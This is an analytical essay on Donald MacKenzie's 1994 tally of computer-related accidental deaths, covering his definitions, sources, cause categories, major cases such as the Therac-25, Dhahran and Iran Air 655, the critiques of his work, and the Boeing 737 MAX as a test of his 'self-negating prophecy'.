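# Donald MacKenzie's 1994 count of computer-related accidental deaths, and its use as a baseline for AI incidents

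## What MacKenzie counted and how

In 1994 Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, published "Computer-related accidental death", in which he tried to count everyone in the world who had died in an accident involving a computer up to the end of 1992. He estimated about 1,100 deaths, give or take 1,000. He attributed roughly nine in ten of them to problems in how people and computers interacted, and far fewer to hardware and software faults. His count could serve as a baseline for deaths in AI incidents, which are events where an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Whether it is a suitable baseline depends first on which deaths he counted and where he found them.

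The article came out in the journal *Science and Public Policy*. MacKenzie reprinted it, "essentially unchanged" apart from light editing, as chapter 9 of his essay collection *Knowing Machines* (1996). His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a first degree in applied mathematics, a 1990 book on nuclear missile guidance, and a research grant, starting in October 1992, on the social side of building highly dependable computer systems. That grant helped pay for the count.

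MacKenzie wanted to know how safe life-critical computer systems were, how many people had died because of their failures, and why. The literature on computer safety was already large, but he found little in it that answered these questions systematically. Writers tended to discuss the same few dangerous failures without placing them in a wider record.

Secrecy was part of the trouble. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, wrote that fear of liability or lost business makes it hard to learn the details behind serious engineering mistakes, though some information may come out where a government agency regulates the equipment. They described the Therac-25 overdoses, a series of accidents with a radiation therapy machine, as the most serious computer-related accidents to date, with the qualification "at least nonmilitary and admitted".

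MacKenzie also pointed to a bureaucratic obstacle. Each industry's regulator dealt with the computers in that industry, usually under arrangements older than the computers, so no public agency collected cases from all industries. He found "islands" of good data, such as a study of automated machinery in British factories, but only one database that covered multiple industries and countries. He called his own contribution "at best modest" and its numbers dubious. He hoped that showing how little systematic information existed would prompt further work, and he thought this lack of information justified official data collection.

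### The definition, word by word

MacKenzie counted only deaths. Including injuries would have added the many people with repetitive strain injury from computer terminals, and he thought the resulting category would be too broad to analyse sensibly. He also chose deaths because newspapers, which his main source drew on, report them more reliably than injuries, and because a death often leads to a formal inquiry whose report a researcher can read. He ended the count at December 1992 to give reports time to surface, and tried to include every earlier case.

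MacKenzie had more trouble with "accidental", because some computer systems exist to kill people. He could easily exclude deaths from military systems that worked as intended, but civilian bystanders were a harder case. Computer-controlled weapons aimed at enemy forces had clearly killed a substantial number of them, from the Vietnam War to the Gulf War. In one sense these deaths are accidents, since the designers and operators would ideally prefer them not to happen. He left them out "reluctantly", because armed forces expect and tacitly accept a certain level of such deaths, and because reliable figures are extremely hard to get. He gave no estimate of their number, so it is unclear how much this decision lowered the total.

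MacKenzie included military deaths that followed from some more clear-cut failure, such as computer-related crashes of military aircraft or a defensive system's failure to stop an incoming missile. He also included the deaths on two airliners. Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 after a navigational error had taken it into Soviet air space, and the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's crew mistook it for an attacking military aircraft. Both were shot down intentionally, but MacKenzie treated the earlier error as the accident. That choice is defensible, but it strongly affects the total, since the two airliners account for 559 of the roughly 1,100 deaths he counted.

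MacKenzie defined "computer" broadly, as any programmable electronic device or system. The definition includes programmable heart pacemakers and those industrial robots that are both electronic and programmable. Robots of the 1960s typically had pneumatic and electromechanical controls, which puts them outside the definition. It is often unclear from reports of robot deaths which kind of robot was involved, so a few of the robot deaths in his count may not belong there.

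"Related" was by far the hardest of the four words to define, and MacKenzie called the other problems negligible by comparison. A computer can be present at an accident, and even control something on which safety depends, without contributing to the accident. He therefore required the computer's presence to be causally important, though not the only cause, since major accidents often, and perhaps usually, have several.

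MacKenzie counted an accident even when the computer had not malfunctioned, if the way people and the system worked together had broken down. Inquiries often blame such accidents on "human error", which he thought too hasty. A designer can make errors more likely by giving operators a confusing display, or by building a system that is safe only if they never make a mistake at a task where occasional mistakes are inevitable. He also counted accidents in which false confidence in a computer, or a specific misunderstanding of it, seemed to be the main reason operators did something they would otherwise have avoided.

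Most of the deaths in the tally qualify under this part of the definition, which is also the vaguest. MacKenzie offered no test for how important a computer's role had to be, and he acknowledged that this was a matter of contestable judgement. He tried to leave out cases where the computer's part was minor, but otherwise leaned towards inclusion, because a critical reader can more easily strike a case off the list than track down marginal cases that were left out.

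### Hard cases

MacKenzie's count does not include the well-known failure of the London Ambulance Service's computer dispatch system, which went into full use in October 1992. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the system needed near-perfect information about each ambulance's location and status, and did not get it. Imperfect information produced more exception messages for the control room to handle. Ambulances were late, callers rang again, and staff and software failed to recognise many of the repeat calls as duplicates, adding to the load. On 26 and 27 October the computer "did not fail in a technical sense". It worked as designed, but the design had fatal flaws. On 4 November a minor programming error crashed it, and the whole system went down because nobody had adequately tested the automatic switch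 to the backup.

Press stories linked the October breakdown to 20 deaths, and a trade union said the untested computer had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry team disagreed. Coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991, almost a year before the changeover, and had not blamed the ambulance service for any death.

In other respects the case fits MacKenzie's definition well. The computer was causally important to the delays, and much of the trouble came from how people and the system worked together. He left the case out because he had no death that a coroner would attribute to a late ambulance. He added that including it would not have changed the totals greatly, and he was right, since another 20 deaths would have raised them by less than 2 per cent.

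MacKenzie did count deaths at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary, where cancer patients received too little radiation in computerised radiotherapy between 1982 and 1991. Many of these patients would have died anyway, and identifying the deaths caused by underdosing required difficult clinical judgements, much as in London. Here, though, the clinical verdict was that underdosing had probably caused some deaths, in the tens rather than the hundreds. He entered them in his table as "tens", so his exact total is 1,075 plus an unspecified number.

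The two decisions differ because the official findings differed. A researcher who can't investigate the accidents himself can hardly do better than rely on official findings, but MacKenzie did not think they were always right. He quoted Martyn Thomas, a commentator on computer safety, as saying that pilots are more than twice as likely to be blamed for an air crash if they died in it. If so, some accidents that belong in the count may be officially recorded as pilot error alone.

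MacKenzie could find no thorough investigation, official or independent, for a substantial number of cases. He kept these if the argument for a computer's involvement was "not wholly implausible", and he rated the evidence for every entry in his table from very good to very poor so that sceptical readers could exclude the weak ones. Excluding those rated poor or very poor would remove 14 of the table's 34 entries (some of which cover several accidents), but only 48 of the 1,075 deaths. The entries with the most deaths involve a few airliners, and he rated the evidence for those fair or good, though parts of one case remained controversial.

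### Where the cases came from

MacKenzie's main source was *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, the American professional society for computing. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, edited it from 1976 to 1993. He died in May 2026, and *In Memoriam* (Spafford and Garfinkel, 2026) credits him with seven decades of chronicling how computer systems fail. In his early years as editor, he occasionally passed on reports of failures in his editor's letter. The volume of reports grew sharply in the early 1980s, and in August 1985 he started an online forum, RISKS, with many contributors. The newsletter then drew on the forum for a regular section headed "Risks to the Public".

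Neumann also indexed the reports. A late edition of the index, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (2015), gives most cases a single line, with letters for the type of failure and an exclamation mark for loss of life. He warned that some cases needed further study and that a few were of "questionable authenticity". He also knew of other cases that had never become public.

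MacKenzie went through every issue of the newsletter looking for apparent computer-related deaths, then checked his list against Neumann's indexes in case he had missed any. Where possible, he obtained the report of an official inquiry or independent investigation. At a minimum, he tried to check the original published story if the newsletter quoted one. Because he expected the newsletter to cover factory accidents poorly, he looked into those separately, through contacts in firms that made robots and in the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces industrial safety rules in Britain.

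A source like this can contain too many cases as well as too few. MacKenzie found that computer professionals were zealous in hunting down computer failures, more so than doctors or lawyers seemed to be about their own colleagues' errors. Reasonably often, an accident reported in the newsletter turned out to have had nothing to do with a computer, and the newsletter frequently printed corrections. MacKenzie removed further cases after checking them himself, and dropped a handful more that looked like legend. Where he could find no reliable source either way, he mostly kept the case and marked it as weak.

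Missing cases worried MacKenzie far more, because checking the listed cases would not reveal them. Neumann put "Illustrative" in his title because he never claimed to be comprehensive. Contributors took most of their reports from the press, overwhelmingly the English-language press, and the minority that came from personal experience almost never involved a death. At best, then, the newsletter covered fatal accidents that had been reported in an English-language newspaper or journal. MacKenzie was suspicious of how few cases came from elsewhere, particularly the former Soviet bloc. Western countries relied on computers more, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

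Within those limits, he thought the coverage of great disasters was good. The press always reports the crash of a large passenger aircraft, a long inquiry normally follows, and the subscribers to RISKS seemed to comb through the findings for any hint of a computer. A death in a factory is less likely to be reported, because it usually involves one person, happens on the premises of an employer who may not want publicity, and may strike editors as too routine to print. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on health and safety at work, makes the same observation about industrial computer failures, which become public only when they are of general interest.

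His separate checks bore this out only in part. Robots were newsworthy, and the newsletter covered deaths involving them reasonably well, if anything too eagerly. Deaths involving other computer-controlled machinery had gone largely unreported, and he considered this the most important systematic gap in his data. He recorded 22 such deaths, of which 18 came from two specialised studies, one British and one French, each covering only a few years. He had only four from all other countries and years. He said there must have been more, and proper figures from the other industrial nations would have raised the total considerably.

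The record is also thinner for earlier years. MacKenzie found no well-documented death before 1978, but the newsletter had begun only in 1976, so some earlier deaths may have gone uncounted. He doubted that many were missed, because specialists had been paying attention to computer safety since the late 1960s and would probably have written about a large number of deaths.

Some causes are also easier to find than others. A broken part often survives even an air crash well enough for investigators to work out what it did. Software errors and electromagnetic interference, in which stray radio signals or other emissions disrupt a computer, leave no such trace. Often investigators can establish them only by re-creating the conditions of the accident and seeing whether the same thing happens again, which can be difficult. MacKenzie suspected that both causes, the two most important technical ones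 in his count, were underreported.

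## The deaths by cause: hardware, software and human-computer interaction

MacKenzie sorted the deaths by what seemed to be the main computer-related cause of each accident. His three categories were physical causes (hardware failures and outside disturbances such as stray radio signals), software errors, and problems in human-computer interaction. He left a few cases unclassified because he knew too little about them.

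| Main computer-related cause | Deaths | Share of 1,075 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical causes | 48 | 4.5% |
| Software error | 30 | 2.8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 988 plus "tens" | 91.9% |
| Insufficient data | 9 | 0.8% |
| Total | 1,075 plus "tens" | 100% |

The percentages leave out the "tens" of deaths at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary, which would raise the interaction share slightly.

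### Physical causes

MacKenzie attributed 46 of the 48 deaths to electromagnetic interference, though often only as a possible cause. The other two were an operator in Britain, killed when a boring machine restarted unexpectedly because of a faulty capacitor, and a person in an American car whose antilock brakes may have failed because of a fire.

Two of the 46 were heart patients. Stray signals reprogrammed their pacemakers, in one case from medical microwave equipment and in the other from an antitheft device. Another 22 people died in crashes of American military helicopters between 1982 and 1987, and two in the crash of an F-111 bomber during the 1986 raid on Libya. Interference is only a suspected cause of these 24 deaths, about half the category. Nobody established that it caused the crashes, and the US Army and the manufacturers denied it for the helicopters.

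The remaining 20 died on HMS *Sheffield*, a British destroyer that an Argentine Exocet missile hit during the Falklands War in 1982. This was the only military case in which officials named interference as the cause. The ship was in urgent contact with another British vessel by satellite, and the transmission stopped its detection equipment from picking up warning signals until it was too late to intercept the missile. MacKenzie could not tell whether the interference had affected a computer or only the radar, but he included the case because he thought it likely enough that a computer was involved.

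Later evidence makes the *Sheffield* harder to classify. The Ministry of Defence's *Report into loss of HMS Sheffield in May 1982* came out in redacted form in 2006 and in full only in 2017. According to the UK Defence Journal, the board of inquiry believed that quick and correct reactions might have frustrated the attack. The captain was a submariner and his second-in-command a helicopter pilot, and neither had experience of air defence or of this type of destroyer. Both were away from the operations room when the missile came in, and the officer in charge of air defence was having a coffee in the wardroom. These human failings have little to do with how anyone used a computer, so they are as much a reason to drop the case from the count as to move it to the human-computer interaction category.

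### Software errors

This category has only two entries. One is the Therac-25, a machine that could treat patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a tungsten target. The radiation then passed through a device that evened it out and greatly weakened it. If an operator entered the treatment data in a particular way, a software error switched the machine to electron mode but left the beam at X-ray strength. The patient then received a massive overdose, which the operator's display did not show.

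Leveson and Turner documented six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. MacKenzie counted two deaths. He left out a third patient, who died of complications from an overdose but already had terminal cancer, and a fourth, who died of cancer, according to the autopsy.

The software was only part of the problem. Leveson and Turner found that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had related software faults but injured nobody, because it had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer did not duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on the software for safety. In its 1983 safety analysis, the manufacturer left out programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

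The other 28 deaths happened at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in February 1991, when a Patriot air defence battery failed to respond to an Iraqi Scud missile that hit an American barracks. To follow a fast target, the Patriot's radar processed only the part of the reflected signal where it expected the target to be, and it used the time since the last detection to predict that position. The system's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer cut the number off after 24 binary digits, which made its times 0.0001 per cent too small.

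A software upgrade introduced a more accurate conversion, but the programmers accidentally left it out in one place. The program therefore used two versions of the time, which drifted further apart the longer it ran. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds. Over that time, an error of 0.0001 per cent comes to 0.36 seconds. Tel Aviv University's *Software Horror Stories*, a list of software failures, gives the same figure. A Scud travels several hundred metres in 0.36 seconds, so the radar searched the wrong place and the battery launched no missiles.

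The US Army knew about the fault. It had warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, and had sent out corrected software more than a week earlier, but the software reached Dhahran a day late. Officials had assumed nobody would run a battery for so long without a restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the error to zero. Even a working Patriot might have missed. The Army claimed to have intercepted 70 per cent of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia, but critics thought the true rate was much lower.

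### Human-computer interaction

North Staffordshire is the clearest case of a failure in human-computer interaction. In the radiation treatment involved, the machine rotates around the patient to aim at the tumour from several angles. This brings the patient's skin closer to the radiation source than the standard 100 centimetres, so staff have to reduce the dose. They had always done this by hand, and they kept doing so after the hospital introduced computerised planning for these treatments in 1982, not realising that the software already made the correction. Applying it twice left about 1,000 patients with too little radiation. A clinical assessment found that this may have harmed 492 of them, of whom 401 had died by mid-1993, though many would have died even with the right dose. The mistake came to light in 1991, when the hospital installed a new planning system.

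Most of the deaths in this category happened in aircraft. In 1979 an airliner on a sightseeing flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. MacKenzie attributed the crash to a failure of communication about the resetting of the navigation system and to the crew's decision to continue in dangerous visual conditions. He rated the evidence as fair, with some aspects controversial.

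A navigational error led to the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, with 269 deaths, and prompted conspiracy theories. Tapes from the airliner that Russia later released point to a simple mistake in which the autopilot followed the compass instead of the inertial navigation system, which works out an aircraft's position without outside signals. The aircraft kept to a constant magnetic heading rather than following its planned route.

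The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 killed 87 people. The investigators' main hypothesis was that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but instructed the aircraft to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At an airliner's approach speed, 3.3 degrees is roughly 1,000 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about three times as fast as the pilots intended. The display showed both settings as two-digit numbers, and the pilots could tell which one they had selected only from a letter code and the symbols on another display. Airbus later changed the vertical speed display to four digits. The two pilots had never flown together before and did little to check each other's actions. The airline had not installed an automatic ground warning on its A320s, partly because it expected too many false alarms.

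Iran Air flight 655, the largest case with 290 deaths, is also the one later researchers have examined most closely. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off and headed towards the ship. The airliner was climbing, and Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system, was tracking the climb correctly, but the crew thought it was descending to attack. The Navy's investigation found no malfunction, but noted that the large display screen could not show altitude in real time. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended looking into a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

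In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traced this gap to the design of Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed the system, had argued for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. Without one, operators in combat had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Jaffe's managers had some reasonable objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators with information.

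Ding also described evidence that Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number, which operators use to call up information on an aircraft, and reassigned the old number to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who checked the altitude under the old number would then have seen a descending aircraft. If this happened, some of the crew read the data correctly, but for the wrong aircraft, and Ding argued that the system should at least have alerted them to the change. The crew may instead have mistaken the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude. Both explanations keep the case in the interaction category, though they put more of the responsibility on the designers. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a paper on investigating such events, used the conflicting accounts of this shootdown to show how hard it is to find their ultimate causes.

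Industrial accidents account for only 32 of the 988 deaths. Robots killed 11 people, ten in Japan and one in the United States. Ordinary machines tend to repeat the same movement, so workers can see where the danger is, but a robot can start suddenly after a pause or change direction. Nearly all the victims were within reach of a robot that was switched on. MacKenzie objected to dismissing this as carelessness, because workers had reasons to get that close, such as cleaning or clearing a small fault, and some early installations had no barriers to keep them out. The other 21 deaths involved other automated equipment, and several happened in a similar way. One British worker was removing boxes that blocked a light beam, and died when clearing the beam restarted the machine.

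### Without the three largest accidents

The number of people who die in a crash depends heavily on how many were on board, which has little to do with the cause. Erebus, flight 007 and flight 655 together account for 816 of the 1,075 deaths, or 76 per cent. Of the other 259, 172 come from interaction problems, 48 from physical causes, 30 from software errors and nine from cases with insufficient data. Excluding these three disasters lowers the interaction share from 92 to 66 per cent, which is still a majority. The uncounted North Staffordshire deaths would add to it.

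Also excluding the cases with poor or very poor evidence raises interaction's share again, because it removes 27 of the 48 physical deaths and all nine unclassified ones, but only 12 of the interaction deaths. Interaction then accounts for 160 of the remaining 211 deaths, or 76 per cent.

Interaction accounts for a smaller share when table entries are counted instead of deaths. MacKenzie listed 17 entries under interaction, seven under physical causes, two under software and eight under insufficient data, so interaction makes up half. Some entries cover several accidents, so this measure is rough. Interaction is still the largest category on all these counts, but the figure of nine in ten depends on the deaths aboard three airliners.

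### Faults that leave no trace

An accident can also be classed as interaction because investigators looked for a technical fault and found none. MacKenzie acknowledged that some of these accidents may have had an undiscovered technical cause, because software errors and radio interference leave few traces.

Two Iraqi Exocet missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf in 1987, killing 37. The ship's electronic warfare system detected the Iraqi aircraft, but the crew apparently received no warning of the missiles. The operator had switched off the audible alarm because it went off too often, and may have missed a warning. Alternatively, the software's information on the Exocet may have been faulty or out of date, or the system may have classed the French-made missile as friendly. If the fault lay in the software, the 37 deaths are in the wrong category.

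The classification of the Strasbourg crash matters even more. The investigators thought a failure of the aircraft's flight control computer improbable but did not rule it out, and both pilots had died. The crash accounts for 87 of the 172 interaction deaths that remain after excluding the three largest accidents. Moving it to a technical category would cut the interaction share of the 259 deaths from 66 to 33 per cent.

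The objection is much weaker for the two airliners that armed forces shot down, which together make up 52 per cent of the tally. Recorded data positively support a human mistake in both cases. However, Gene Rochlin (1990) pointed out in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* that investigators could not extract the data from the *Vincennes*'s Aegis display system, so they could not confirm what the senior officers had done at their consoles.

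### System accidents

MacKenzie also pointed out that some of the accidents he had classed as technical had human and organisational causes too. At Dhahran, correct code, faster delivery of the new software or a 90-second restart would each have removed the timing error. He classed the accident as a software failure, but the Army's assumption about how long anyone would run a Patriot battery mattered just as much.

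MacKenzie suggested that many computer-related deaths result from system accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents in which several failures interact, rather than those caused by one faulty part. Leveson and Turner took the same view, writing that "most accidents are system accidents" and that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake. MacKenzie called the idea plausible but unproven, because investigators had studied so few of his cases in enough depth. If it is right, the percentages in the table reflect the cause he judged most important in each accident, not how many deaths better software or hardware could have prevented, since an accident with several necessary causes can be prevented by removing any one of them.

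Ding disagreed with applying Perrow's theory to Dhahran. Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are highly complex and whose parts affect one another quickly. The Patriot fits that description, but its fault was well understood and a fix existed. Ding blamed the poor connection between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. This counts against the claim that the accident was inevitable, but not against MacKenzie's more modest point that several failures combined to cause it.

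### The *Vincennes* and the *Sides*

MacKenzie also worried about accidents in which people made a disastrous mistake even though the computer seems to have worked properly, and he turned to Rochlin for an explanation. The crew of the nearby frigate *Sides*, which had less advanced equipment than the *Vincennes*, tracked the same airliner and decided that it was no threat seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

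Rochlin thought Aegis had changed the crew's role. He had spent time on American aircraft carriers, where the equipment feeds information to a tactical officer who works out what is happening. On the *Vincennes*, the computer-run missile system was central, and the captain's main job was to decide whether to let it fire. The crew of the *Sides* could try out different explanations until one fitted the data, but the *Vincennes* crew, short of time and trained to operate a system built to stop air attacks, acted as though they were under such an attack. MacKenzie concluded more generally that people may understand a situation less well when they no longer have to make sense of the data themselves.

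Rochlin accepted that stress had contributed, but not that it explained or excused the mistake. He argued that a warship that cannot work in combat has failed as a weapon system. He also rejected the Navy's claim that Aegis had worked correctly, because without Aegis the shootdown might never have happened.

A comparison of only two ships cannot separate the effect of their computers from the other differences between them. Rochlin himself wrote that the *Sides* was a less valuable target and under less pressure. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle and turning so sharply that loose books and equipment flew around its control room, and its air defence officer was new to the job. The commanders may have differed too. A 1993 account from the U.S. Naval Institute describes an earlier encounter in which the *Vincennes* ordered the *Sides* to follow an Iranian warship, and the captain of the *Sides*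 protested because he thought this would inflame the situation.

An analysis on The Cove, an Australian Army website, suggests that more automation might have prevented the shootdown. The crew had matched the airliner to a threat manually, and in automatic mode Aegis might have classed it as friendly.

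## What the total says about how safe computers were

A baseline for accidents can be the total number of deaths, a rate that divides deaths by exposure (the amount of use, such as hours flown or patients treated), or a profile of causes that gives the share of deaths from each kind of failure. MacKenzie's tally supplies a total and a profile of causes but no rate, and only a rate can show how safe a technology is to use. For example, if the number of flights triples while deaths double, more people die but each flight is safer.

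### The range of 1,100 ± 1,000

MacKenzie set both ends of the ± 1,000 range by judgement, not by statistical calculation, although he wrote it the way scientists write measurement error. The two ends concern different problems.

The lower end depends on definitions. A critic could exclude most of the human-computer interaction cases by attributing them to human error alone. Removing all of them except the North Staffordshire underdoses leaves 87 deaths plus the unspecified "tens", which is close to MacKenzie's minimum of about 100. He thought it would take "bizarre" definitions to get a much lower figure. A reader who accepted every possible objection might count only the two Therac-25 deaths.

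The upper end of the estimate depends on missed cases, which MacKenzie thought could add about 1,000 deaths at most. For the true figure to be much higher, he would have had to miss or misclassify at least one disaster with several hundred deaths. He considered this unlikely because Neumann had so many diligent correspondents.

MacKenzie left out some borderline accidents. An Airbus A320 crashed near Bangalore in 1990, killing more than 90 people, and the official inquiry suggested that the pilots may have relied too much on an automatic system that increases engine thrust. Peter Mellor, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, argued that this crash was computer-related. MacKenzie found the case for this weaker than for the Strasbourg crash. Including the Bangalore deaths would have raised his total by about 9 per cent.

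The two ends of the range are answers to different questions, so it makes more sense to choose a definition first than to read the range as a confidence interval, with some known probability that the true number lies between 100 and 2,100. On MacKenzie's broad definition, the true number was probably above 1,100, because the cases with weak evidence account for few deaths and he was almost certain that he had missed a substantial number.

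### Why there is no rate

MacKenzie could not calculate rates because he had no figures for how much people had used computerised radiotherapy machines, how far they had flown in aircraft that depended on computers, or how many hours they had worked near robots. He also doubted that a combined rate would mean much, because the risks of such different activities are hard to compare.

Even a death rate would not have shown whether computers had made an activity safer or more dangerous. MacKenzie would also have needed the rate for the same activity without computers. He thought such a comparison might work for radiotherapy. Computers had become so central to long-range aviation that the comparison there would really be between two periods in the history of flight, and effective missile defence without computers is hard to imagine.

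MacKenzie also could not find a clear trend. The three large airliner disasters, in 1979, 1983 and 1988, dominate the yearly figures. Excluding them hardly helps, because 87 of the remaining 259 deaths come from the Strasbourg crash in 1992, the last year of the count. He expected the past to be a poor guide to the future, because computers were becoming more common, more complex and more important to safety.

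MacKenzie compared computers with other causes of death. Even 2,000 deaths worldwide, near the top of his range, would be less than half the 4,274 people who died on British roads in 1992. He concluded that computer-related accidents had not been a major cause of death. That is correct, but it shows only that such deaths were rare. Almost everyone in Britain used the roads in 1992, whereas few people worked beside a robot or had computerised radiotherapy. Road deaths have also fallen since then, which changes the comparison. *Computer Bugs in Hospitals* (Thomas and Thimbleby, 2018) gives 1,713 British road deaths for 2013, 60 per cent fewer than in 1992.

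MacKenzie did not think the low total justified complacency. In scheduled air travel, which has an excellent safety record, even a few major accidents are worrying. Deaths are also only part of the harm. In the British factory data that Rosi Edwards compiled for the Health and Safety Executive, for every death there were 14 major injuries, such as a broken arm or leg, and 40 minor injuries, which kept someone from their normal work for more than three days. These ratios are rough, because Edwards had identified only five deaths. They also do not apply to the whole tally, since serious injuries in air travel are typically fewer than deaths.

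### Too grey, too obvious or too narrow

The road comparison irritated Eric Laithwaite, an emeritus professor of engineering at Imperial College London, who reviewed MacKenzie's book for Times Higher Education in *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech* (1996). Laithwaite admired the rest of the book, but he thought the category of computer-related accidental death was so "grey" that MacKenzie should have left it alone. He also thought it was too obvious to state that computers were not a major killer. He objected to counting the 28 soldiers killed at Dhahran because, he wrote, the real cause was surely that people had ordered the missile to be fired.

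MacKenzie's definition allows for other causes, which at least partly answers the point about Dhahran. Someone decided to fire the Scud, but a software error still stopped the Patriot battery from responding. MacKenzie conceded that some readers might refuse to call these deaths accidental, and he acknowledged how unclear the category's boundaries were.

The objection that the finding was obvious is harder to answer, since few people in 1994 can have thought that computers killed more people than cars did. But MacKenzie put more weight on a different conclusion, that technical failure alone had seldom caused these deaths, which he thought "reasonably robust" despite the poor data. That conclusion was less obvious, given how much money was going into purely technical ways of making computers safer.

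By contrast, Brian Martin, who worked in science and technology studies at the University of Wollongong in Australia, thought the study was too narrow because it left out deaths from computer manufacturing and from computers used in weapons. MacKenzie had already given his reasons for excluding deaths from weapons that worked as intended. He did not discuss computer manufacturing, but under his definition a death in a computer factory would count only if a computer had helped to cause it.

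MacKenzie's tally can't show how many deaths computing has caused altogether, and Martin's objection is a good one if that is the question. But MacKenzie was asking how safe life-critical systems were, and his exclusions are reasonable for that purpose.

### The self-negating prophecy

MacKenzie himself found the low total puzzling, especially the 30 deaths from software errors. He saw reasons to think computers inherently dangerous. Changing a single bit of a program or its data can have devastating effects, and installing two or three identical computers gives little protection against a design error that they all share. He explained the puzzle as a "self-negating prophecy", a belief that makes itself untrue. His argument runs as follows:

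1. Software often fails when people first use it for real work.
2. Even so, few people had died in computer-related accidents, and very few because of software errors.
3. Designers believed that computers were dangerous. They were reluctant to let them control hazardous processes, and they kept hardware interlocks, backup systems and other safeguards.
4. The good record was therefore partly a result of the designers' distrust, and it might not last if they came to trust computers more.

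MacKenzie supported the first premise with an anecdote about David Benson, a computer science professor at Washington State University. Benson had asked on several electronic bulletin boards for an example of a real-time system, one that must keep up with events as they happen, that had worked adequately the first time outsiders used it for anything but testing. He received only one suggestion, and even that was controversial. The anecdote is consistent with *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, in which the Oxford computer scientist Hoare (1996) cited crude estimates of one to ten errors per thousand lines in professionally written programs.

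The second premise lacks exposure data, meaning figures for how much computers were used where they could kill someone. Deaths could have been few because the computers were safe or because few computers were in a position to kill anyone. MacKenzie's argument allows for both, since cautious designers would have kept computers out of dangerous roles as well as surrounding them with safeguards. Without the exposure data, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

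MacKenzie called the third premise "almost certainly" right but did not test it. The best evidence for it in his cases is the contrast between the Therac-25 and the older Therac-20, whose hardware safeguards made up for its software faults. The contrast is telling, but it involves only one pair of machines.

Hoare cited MacKenzie's analysis as evidence that incorrect programs had turned out to be a far less serious problem than experts had predicted, but he got the numbers wrong. He wrote of "several thousand" deaths, with only "ten or so" due to software errors, mostly in radiotherapy. MacKenzie counted about 1,100 deaths, 30 of them due to software errors, and 28 of those 30 were at Dhahran.

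Hoare credited ordinary engineering: strict design reviews, thorough testing, the steady removal of errors from products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Over-engineering resembles MacKenzie's explanation, since it includes extra checks that programmers write because they do not trust the rest of the system. Other parts of Hoare's explanation do not depend on distrust. He argued, for example, that people use even general-purpose programs in such stereotyped ways that most remaining errors hardly ever matter. If he was right, the safety record could stay good even with somewhat less caution. A count of deaths cannot show which explanation is better.

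MacKenzie's prophecy also concerns the people who use computers. Operators who believe a system is completely reliable may stop checking it and so make it dangerous. Contributors to Neumann's newsletter called this the "Titanic effect", meaning that the safer people believe a system to be, the more catastrophic its accidents are. The field therefore had to make computers safer without convincing people that they were safe.

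### The Boeing 737 MAX

If MacKenzie was right, accidents should follow when designers give software more control and leave out independent safeguards. The Boeing 737 MAX looks like such a case. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 189 people died when a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and 157 died when an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. Those 346 deaths are nearly a third as many as MacKenzie found worldwide up to 1992.

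Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if it appeared to be too high. MCAS judged this from a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesian investigators found that this made MCAS vulnerable to a faulty sensor, and that the sensor it was using on the Lion Air aircraft was a badly calibrated replacement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

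The crew was the remaining safeguard. Pilots could stop the automatic movements with two switches, as a different crew had done on the same aircraft the night before, but the crew on the fatal flight did not. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". Partly because of those assumptions, the use of a single sensor "met all certification" requirements.

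After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and could never push too hard for the pilots to override. A designer who distrusted the software might have insisted on these limits from the start, and in that respect the case fits MacKenzie's argument.

The history of aircraft certification is also consistent with this. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) noted that many people credited aviation's excellent software record to its certification process and the culture around it. The 737 MAX went through that process, and both Boeing and the American aviation regulator suggested that its certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee saw two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months as clear evidence that the regulatory system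 was fundamentally flawed.

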